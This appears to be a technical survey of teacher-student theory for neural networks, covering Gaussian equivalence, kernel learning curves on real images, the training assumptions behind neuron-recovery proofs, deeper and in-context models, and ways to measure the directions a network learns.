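Images also seem to have fewer degrees of freedom than pixels. The hidden-manifold model, from *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019), builds this into the teacher-student set-up. It draws a short list c of D Gaussian variables and turns it into a longer input,

xₙ = f(aₙ · c), with n running from 1 to d,

where f is a fixed nonlinear function and the vectors aₙ are fixed. The teacher computes the label from c, while the student receives only x.

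*The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) gives conditions on f and the weight matrices under which the student's projections wₖ · x and the teacher's projections of c are jointly Gaussian to a good approximation, even though the inputs x are not Gaussian. The loss then depends only on the covariances of these projections, as it does for Gaussian inputs.

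For example, let f be the sign function and let the aₙ be random vectors of length one in a high-dimensional space. Each input coordinate is then +1 or −1. For the student's projections, it behaves approximately like

0.80 (aₙ · c) + 0.60 × independent Gaussian noise.

The first number, √(2/π), is the coefficient of the part of the sign function that is linear in aₙ · c, and the second makes the total variance one. The nonlinearity's effect on c acts like noise for the student.

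In this model, the student's weight vectors have d entries and the teacher's have D, so the angle between them is undefined and neuron recovery needs a new definition. One can compare only their projections, by measuring the correlation between wₖ · x and the teacher's projection of c.

The equivalence is useful only if it holds throughout training, which depends on what the student learns. Gheissari and Jagannath proved a version for one-pass SGD when the input coordinates are independent and the weights stay bounded. In Bardone and Goldt's task, by contrast, the projection of the input onto v is distinctly non-Gaussian, so once a neuron aligns with v, its input is no longer Gaussian. A Gaussian description is therefore most reliable before the student has learned the non-Gaussian features of its data.

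### Predicted learning curves on real images

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, put a Gaussian description of images to a direct test. They use kernel regression, the limit of lazy training. A kernel method learns some functions of the input from fewer examples than others, in an order set by the kernel's eigenvalues. Their central assumption is that, on real images, the functions the kernel picks out are close to Hermite polynomials of the principal components, which are the uncorrelated directions of the data, each rescaled to variance one. A polynomial that uses component i to degree pᵢ then has an eigenvalue of about

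c_p · Πᵢ γᵢ^(pᵢ),

where γᵢ is the variance of component i, p is the total degree, and c_p depends on the kernel.

When the input components have unequal variances, a function's degree alone no longer determines how early the kernel learns it. For example, suppose strong components have variance 1, weak components have variance 0.01, and c₂ is a tenth of c₁. The product of two strong components then has eigenvalue 0.1c₁, while a single weak component has eigenvalue 0.01c₁, so the kernel learns the quadratic function before the linear one.

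To predict a learning curve, Karkada and colleagues need only the covariance matrix of the images and the coefficients of the target in these polynomials. They measure the coefficients from labelled examples. Because real images are not exactly Gaussian, the polynomials are not quite orthogonal, and averaging their products with the labels overestimates many coefficients. Making the polynomials orthogonal on the actual images before averaging corrects this.

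The predicted curves of test error against sample size lie close to the measured ones on CIFAR-5m (an enlarged version of CIFAR10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. The targets include real labels grouped into two classes and artificial polynomials. For polynomials of ImageNet images, the theory also predicts how many examples are needed to reduce the mean squared error to 0.5, including the constant factors that most results in this field leave out.

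The agreement gets worse as the data become simpler, from CIFAR to SVHN, then to MNIST digits and tabular data, because the individual coordinates become less Gaussian. It also fails when the kernel is too narrow compared with the spread of the data. For some kernels, including the tangent kernel of a ReLU network, the inputs must also vary substantially in many directions, so that their lengths are nearly equal.

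Karkada and colleagues use the Gaussian approximation only to work out which functions are easy for the kernel to learn. They take the target's coefficients from real images and labels, so their predictions reflect much of the non-Gaussian structure that distinguishes the classes. This is why the predictions can be good on CIFAR-5m even though accuracy drops sharply when statistics beyond the covariance are removed from CIFAR10.

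They also trained three-layer ReLU networks whose first-layer weights do adapt to the target. Each network learned one Hermite polynomial of CIFAR-5m images, with a fresh batch of data at each step. The training time needed to reach a mean squared error of 0.1 was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the polynomial's predicted eigenvalue. By this rule, the linear function of the weak component above would take about three times as long to learn as the quadratic function of the strong ones. These targets are still planted, since the researchers chose each polynomial. They measured training time but did not test whether any neurons lined up with the polynomial's directions.

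## What the analyses assume about the optimiser, the depth and the teacher

Besides Gaussian inputs, most of the proofs assume simplified training, a single hidden layer and labels generated by a teacher. The table lists the training assumptions behind six leading results; r is the dimension of the teacher's subspace.

| Result | What the student recovers | Student width | Layers trained | Use of data | Step size | Initial weights |
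|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath | One direction | One neuron | First only | One pass | Vanishing | Random, length one |
| Stöger and Soltanolkotabi | Matrix of a quadratic teacher | Any K ≥ M | First only | Reused | Small, fixed | Tiny |
| Zhou and Ge | Neurons | Exponential in r | First, then output, then both | Unlimited data | One large step, then small ones | Random |
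| Zhang and colleagues | Subspace, then function | Grows slower than any power of d | First, then output | Reused within each stage | Moderately large | Tiny, in pairs |
| Montanari and Wang | Directions, weakly | Fixed as d grows | First only | Reused | Fixed | Random, length one |
| Zhou, Barbier and Goldt | Neurons | Same as the teacher, proportional to d | First only | One pass | Vanishing | Random, length about one |

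In every row, the output weights stay fixed while the student learns the teacher's directions. Other assumptions have become less common. Only two of the six results still need one-pass training with vanishing step sizes, and several start from weights of ordinary size. But practitioners usually train a classifier's layers jointly, reuse data, and use ordinary step sizes and initial weights, and no row combines all four.

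### Training the layers separately

While the student's output is close to zero, its error on each example is about −yᵢ, regardless of the individual neurons' weights. If the output weights are also frozen, each neuron trains almost independently of the others, so an analysis can treat it separately. Once the first layer stops training, the student is linear in its output weights, so a convex loss has no spurious minima with respect to those weights. Fitting the output weights on fresh examples also keeps the learned features independent of the data used in that stage.

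The resulting algorithms contain steps that nobody uses in practice. In the procedure of Zhang and colleagues, for instance, the last first-layer step uses a much larger learning rate than the others, to bring the tiny neurons up to normal size. They also trained both layers of a four-neuron quadratic student in the ordinary way, with the Adam optimiser. For each dimension d, they looked for the smallest exponent α at which d^α examples gave a low test error, and α fell as d grew. This fits their theory but does not establish the limit, because a constant factor in the number of examples is enough to make α fall. If training always needed 50d examples, α would be 1.85 for d = 100 and 1.42 for d = 10,000.

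Some proofs cover jointly trained layers, but only in special cases, such as the linear target of Tinaz and colleagues and the last stage of Zhou and Ge's algorithm. Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound tracks only the first layer and holds for any method of training the others, provided the gradients stay well behaved. Training the layers together is therefore unlikely to remove the long search that a high information exponent causes.

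Some analyses never train the output weights. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt keep them fixed because training them would add quantities to their equations. This choice can change the outcome. In the analysis by Goldt and colleagues, for example, it changed the effect of extra neurons when the labels are noisy. Raphaël Berthier and colleagues used an intermediate approach for a one-neuron teacher, letting the output weights learn much faster than the first layer. The output weights then stay close to the best values for the current neurons, so only the first layer's motion needs an equation.

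### Weights on a sphere

Rescaling a neuron to length one after every step leaves its overlap with the teacher as the only number to track. Without rescaling, gradient noise gradually lengthens the weight vector, so the same pull towards the teacher turns it through a smaller angle. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt use a weaker constraint, which fixes the total squared length of all the neurons but not the length of each one. In their simulations, the individual lengths still stayed close to the average.

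Analyses of single-index targets no longer need this assumption. With isotropic Gaussian inputs, a bounded link function and information exponent k ≥ 3, Braun and colleagues' upper bound and Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound for plain one-pass SGD match the spherical analysis up to logarithmic factors.

Both results also simplify the problem by using the correlation loss, −y S(x). For a ReLU student this loss has no minimum, because doubling the length of a well-aligned neuron doubles the amount by which it lowers the loss. The results therefore describe when the student finds the direction, but not how well it finally fits the labels.

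### Vanishing steps

With very small steps, the noise in individual gradients averages out and the weights follow a smooth path that a differential equation describes. Practitioners use much larger steps, and this affects training. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so if λ is above 2/η, the weights oscillate around the minimum and move further from it with each step. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which the largest curvature of the loss rises during full-batch training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays there. The oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which stops the curvature from rising further.

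A smooth flow with an added penalty on curvature now closely predicts the path that several full-batch optimisers take when training realistic networks. Recovery proofs might be able to add such a penalty to their differential equations, but none of the six results in the table does so.

This kind of correction may not be enough when large steps change what the student can find. Tsiolis and colleagues showed that the step size can determine whether the number of samples needed depends on the information exponent or the generative exponent. Zhang and colleagues also note that their power iteration fails if the learning rate is too small. Montanari and Wang analyse gradient descent with a fixed step size, but their exact description of training holds only for a number of steps that does not grow with d.

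### Why one pass suits language models

Developers train image classifiers on the same data repeatedly because labelled images are scarce. CIFAR10 has only 50,000 training images, so 100 passes process five million images, nearly all repeats. Text is far more plentiful, and every token in it (a word or part of a word) serves as a label for the text before it. The compute needed for training grows with the number of tokens processed, new or repeated, so a developer with enough text usually gains more from new text than from repeats. This is why Zhou, Barbier and Goldt regard one-pass training as close to current practice for language models.

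If every batch is new, the loss on a batch before the update is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, and the student cannot fit noise by seeing the same examples again. Simon and colleagues describe modern systems as having hundreds of billions of parameters and training on trillions of tokens. Such systems have fewer parameters than training tokens, so they are not overparameterised in the second sense.

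Training on the same text a second time could still matter, because two consecutive steps on each example are enough to lower the exponent for many single-index targets. This relies on the first step changing how the neuron responds to the example. In pretraining, many other updates come between the two uses, and the existing proofs do not show whether the change lasts through them.

The optimisers also differ. Language-model developers mostly use adaptive methods such as Adam, and Simon and colleagues say it is an open problem why these outperform plain SGD on language models.

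### What a third layer can save

A two-layer student learns efficiently when the target depends on a few directions. Some targets have no such directions but are still simple in another way. Take

y = p(x)³, where p(x) = xᵀAx − tr A,

and A is a symmetric matrix with many eigenvalues of similar size, scaled so that p has variance one. The label depends on every direction in the input space, so there is no small subspace to recover. As a polynomial in x it has degree six, and a kernel method needs about d⁶ samples to learn it.

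However, p(x) is nearly Gaussian because it is a sum of many small independent terms. The label is therefore strongly correlated with p itself, just as the cube of a projection is correlated with the projection, and p is only quadratic in x. A regression on all quadratic functions of x finds p from about d² samples, treating the rest of the label as noise. Learning the cube, a function of one variable, then takes few further samples. For d = 100, this reduces the number of samples from about 10¹² to about 10⁴.

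A three-layer network can carry out both stages. In 2023 Zihao Wang, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee proved that such a network learns g(p(x)) from about dᵏ samples, where p belongs to a large class of polynomials of degree k and g is a polynomial of degree q. Kernel methods need about d^(kq). For quadratic p, an earlier proof by Nichani, Alex Damian and Lee needed about d⁴ samples. In both proofs the first layer supplies fixed random features and the upper layers train one after the other. The network recovers the intermediate function p, but its first-layer neurons need not match any part of the target.

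In 2025, Yatin Dandi and colleagues added a narrower first stage to the target, which projects the d-dimensional input onto d^ε directions, with ε below one. The target then computes a polynomial of these projections and finally a function of the result. If the projection reduces a 10,000-dimensional input to 100 dimensions, a quadratic has about 5,000 coefficients instead of 50 million. A student that first finds the 100-dimensional subspace can learn the polynomial from far fewer samples. Dandi and colleagues also train their three-layer network one layer at a time.

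### All layers at once

Bruna (2026), in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, analyses a deeper network whose layers train together. Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi introduced the target in 2021 as a simplified convolutional network. With two layers, the input is a set of d patches x₁, …, x_d, each with d numbers, and

f(x) = φ(Σⱼ θ₂ⱼ φ(θ₁ · xⱼ)).

The same direction θ₁ extracts one number from every patch, and θ₂ combines these numbers. With K layers, the input has dᴷ numbers but the teacher has only Kd weights. The student has the same form as the teacher, so it is not overparameterised in the first sense.

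Suppose each of the student's K directions starts with an overlap of about 1/√d. To leading order, the correlation between student and teacher is proportional to the product m₁m₂⋯m_K of the overlaps. The pull on the first direction is then proportional to the product of the other K − 1 overlaps, or about d^(−(K−1)/2), the same as for a single neuron with information exponent K. The earlier noise argument therefore gives about dᴷ⁻¹ samples. Bruna proves this count, up to logarithmic factors, for one-pass SGD with all layers training at the same rate.

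For K = 3 and d = 100, that is about 10,000 samples for an input of a million numbers. A single neuron without shared weights could find the linear part of the target, but it would need about a million samples because it has a million weights to set.

The hard part of the proof is that the product formula is only approximate. The nonlinearities add errors of relative size 1/√d, or 0.1 in this example, while the initial pull is only 0.01. More data cannot average these errors away, because they are part of the target. Bruna shows that they consist of a few structured terms of decreasing size, plus a remainder smaller than the pull, which is enough to control their effect on training.

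The result requires Gaussian inputs, a smooth φ with a non-zero average slope, directions spread over many coordinates, and weights kept on spheres. Training uses a correlation objective and succeeds from a random start with a probability that stays above a fixed positive value as d grows. A spectral method needs only slightly more than d^⌈K/2⌉ samples (K/2 is rounded up), so SGD is not the most sample-efficient method for K ≥ 4. Under further conditions on φ, Bruna also proves lower bounds on the error of shallow networks in approximating the target, so part of the benefit of depth comes from what the network can represent.

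Depth does not help with every target. Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound also covers deep students, under their assumption about gradients. For a product of p suitable functions of perpendicular projections, the information exponent is p, and one-pass SGD needs about dᵖ⁻¹ samples however many layers follow the first. In the hierarchical examples, by contrast, the label correlates directly with the intermediate feature.

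A deeper teacher can also require more data. Barbier and colleagues found this by calculating how well a student can possibly learn a random deep teacher with the same architecture. As the amount of data increases, the student's layers align with the corresponding teacher layers in turn, starting with the one nearest the input. This is the order as data increases, not as training proceeds, which their theory does not cover.

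### Single-index targets in a prompt

A pretrained language model can often infer a new task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) study a simple version of this ability in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*. Each prompt contains L examples of y = g(v · x), followed by a new input x₀ whose label the model must predict. The direction v differs between prompts, while the link g stays the same.

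They compare two models with one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that combines information across a prompt in language models. The feature learner computes

u = (1/L) Σᵢ yᵢ (x₀ · Wxᵢ),

then applies a learned function to u. If pretraining covers many different directions v, none of them is special, and the best W is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The model then effectively averages yᵢxᵢ over the prompt and takes the dot product with x₀. This average is the same vector that a single large gradient step adds to every neuron, and it points along v when g has a linear part. The learned function then only has to turn an estimate of v · x₀ into a label.

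The kernel learner instead transforms the inputs with fixed polynomial features before the attention layer. Gu and colleagues prove that, with ample and varied pretraining, it needs a prompt of order dᵏ examples to learn the degree-k part of g, while the feature learner captures all degrees at once when L is of order d. For d = 100 and a cubic part, the kernel learner needs on the order of a million examples and the feature learner on the order of a hundred. The kernel learner can do better on tasks used in pretraining, if there were few of them and pretraining was long enough. This last comparison comes from the replica method and agrees with simulations, but has not been proved.

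The analysis keeps some familiar simplifications. The feature learner trains its attention layer first and its output function second, and g must have information exponent one. Recovery also has a different meaning here, because the weights contain a general procedure for finding v, and v itself appears only in the calculation for a particular prompt. Comparing the trained weights with any one teacher would therefore not show whether recovery had succeeded.

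### When no teacher fits

One way to relax the assumption of a planted teacher is to study a misspecified model, in which hidden directions still generate the labels but the student has the wrong form to match them. For example, Montanari and Wang trained a GeLU neuron on the labels (v · x)², and it aligned with v but could not fit them. Recovery is still well defined in such cases, because v exists whether or not the student can fit the labels.

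An agnostic guarantee goes further and assumes nothing about where the labels come from. It compares the student with the best network N in some class:

L(S) ≤ min L(N) + ε.

If the class contains a planted teacher and the labels have no noise, the minimum loss is zero and the student must learn the teacher's function. Otherwise the guarantee concerns only prediction, and there may be no true neurons to find. Zhang and colleagues say their network learns "agnostically", but the labels they assume are noiseless polynomials of a few projections, so their theorem is not an agnostic guarantee.

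Agnostic guarantees are much harder to obtain for neurons than for fixed features. Yehudai and Shamir's result on low-degree polynomials is agnostic, because it compares the student with the best polynomial, but in its proof the features hardly change during training. In 2020 Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Nikos Zarifis proved that, for Gaussian inputs with arbitrary labels, matching even the best single ReLU neuron to within ε has a statistical-query complexity of d raised to a power that grows as ε shrinks.

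Very different networks can fit almost equally well, as Zimmermann and colleagues showed with a three-neuron example. This is a problem for defining recovery without a teacher as finding the neurons of the best small network. If even the best small network for some real dataset left an error of a few per cent, there would be little reason to regard its neurons as the true ones.

Defenders of the teacher-student approach reply that a network can approximate very general targets. Barbier and colleagues cite universal approximation, the theorem that a wide enough network can approximate any reasonable function. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a small network is enough, though, and recovery depends on the teacher being small or having a special structure. Montanari and Wang argue more specifically that a multi-index model with a bounded number of directions approximates a two-layer network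 well if the network's output weights have a bounded average size. This supports searching for a subspace more than searching for individual neurons.

### Measuring the directions a function uses

Any differentiable function has directions along which it varies most, so one can look for a subspace without a planted teacher. The average gradient outer product of a function f is the d × d matrix

G = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ],

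where ∇f(x) lists the derivatives of f with respect to the inputs. For f(x) = x₁² + x₂² and Gaussian inputs, the gradient is (2x₁, 2x₂, 0, …, 0), so G has the entry 4 in its first two diagonal places and zeros everywhere else. Its eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues span the hidden subspace but say nothing about individual neurons. If a function depends strongly on a few directions and weakly on many others, the eigenvalues show how gradual the transition is.

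In 2024 Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported that WᵀW, where the rows of W are the first-layer weight vectors of a trained network, is roughly proportional to that network's G. Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic and inexact, but note that it often predicts the leading eigenvectors of WᵀW very accurately and that similar rules hold in deeper layers. Theorists have only partly explained the rule.

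The rule would fail for a very wide lazy network, whose random initial weights make WᵀW close to a multiple of the identity. Training hardly changes WᵀW in such a network, even if the fitted function depends mostly on a few directions. Where the rule holds and G has a few dominant directions, the first layer must have grown along them. This is evidence that trained networks find low-dimensional structure, although real data has no planted subspace to compare it with.

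G can reveal a planted subspace before the predictor is accurate. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*. They fit a fixed kernel to noisy labels from a multi-index polynomial of ±1 inputs and calculate G from the fitted function. With slightly more than dᵖ samples, the kernel learns essentially only the part of the target up to degree p. If that part varies along every hidden direction, the leading eigenvectors of G span the whole subspace, even if the prediction error is still large.

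For the target (v · x)³, the linear part is enough to identify v. With d = 10,000, finding v takes about d^1.5 = 10⁶ samples, ignoring constants, while accurate prediction with the same kernel takes about 10¹². The theorem requires that no single input coordinate have a large weight in the hidden subspace, as do the universality results for non-Gaussian inputs.

One can then project the inputs onto the subspace and fit the target in a few dimensions. The Recursive Feature Machine algorithm repeats a similar procedure, in which it fits a kernel, calculates G and uses G to reweight the inputs for the next fit. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the algorithm identified the subspace long before its predictions became accurate. Their theorem covers only a single fit.

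The kernel in this theorem never changes, so the theorem does not prove that a network learns features. It shows that the teacher's directions can be recovered even from the output of a lazy student, whose neurons stay where they started. Low-dimensional structure in G is therefore weak evidence of neuron recovery, and one has to examine the weights as well.

### Solvable cases or separate worlds

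Simon and colleagues compare multi-index models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists study because they can solve them and because the solutions suggest what to look for in more complicated systems. In this view, a planted teacher can be unrealistic as long as it reveals mechanisms, such as the order in which a network learns the parts of a task, that researchers can then test in larger systems. Simon and colleagues add that any complete theory of deep learning would have to include these simple cases. They concede that each nonlinear model captures only part of the behaviour and that "no unified framework has emerged".

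A sceptic can answer that physicists apply the same equation to hydrogen and to heavier atoms, and have approximations for extending the analysis from one to the other. Gradient descent is also the same in a planted model and a large network, but nobody has a comparable way to extend results from Gaussian inputs and a small teacher to photographs or text. Small changes to the set-up can also alter the predictions greatly, as using each example twice does for the link z³ − 3z. On this reading, each theorem explains its own set-up, and one cannot tell in advance which theorem applies to a real network.

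Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories are already useful. Their best example is a rule for scaling learning rates and initial weights with width, which lets developers tune a small model and use the same settings on a large one. The rule came from the infinite-width analyses in which neurons keep moving, so it shows that a solvable limit can be useful in practice. But it does not depend on a planted teacher, so it supports the general programme more than the study of planted models.

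The experiments of Karkada and colleagues come closer to testing planted models. Theory predicted how fast kernels, and to some extent networks, would learn chosen polynomials of real images. The sceptical objection would be much weaker if a theory could also predict, before training, which directions a network will find when the labels are real.
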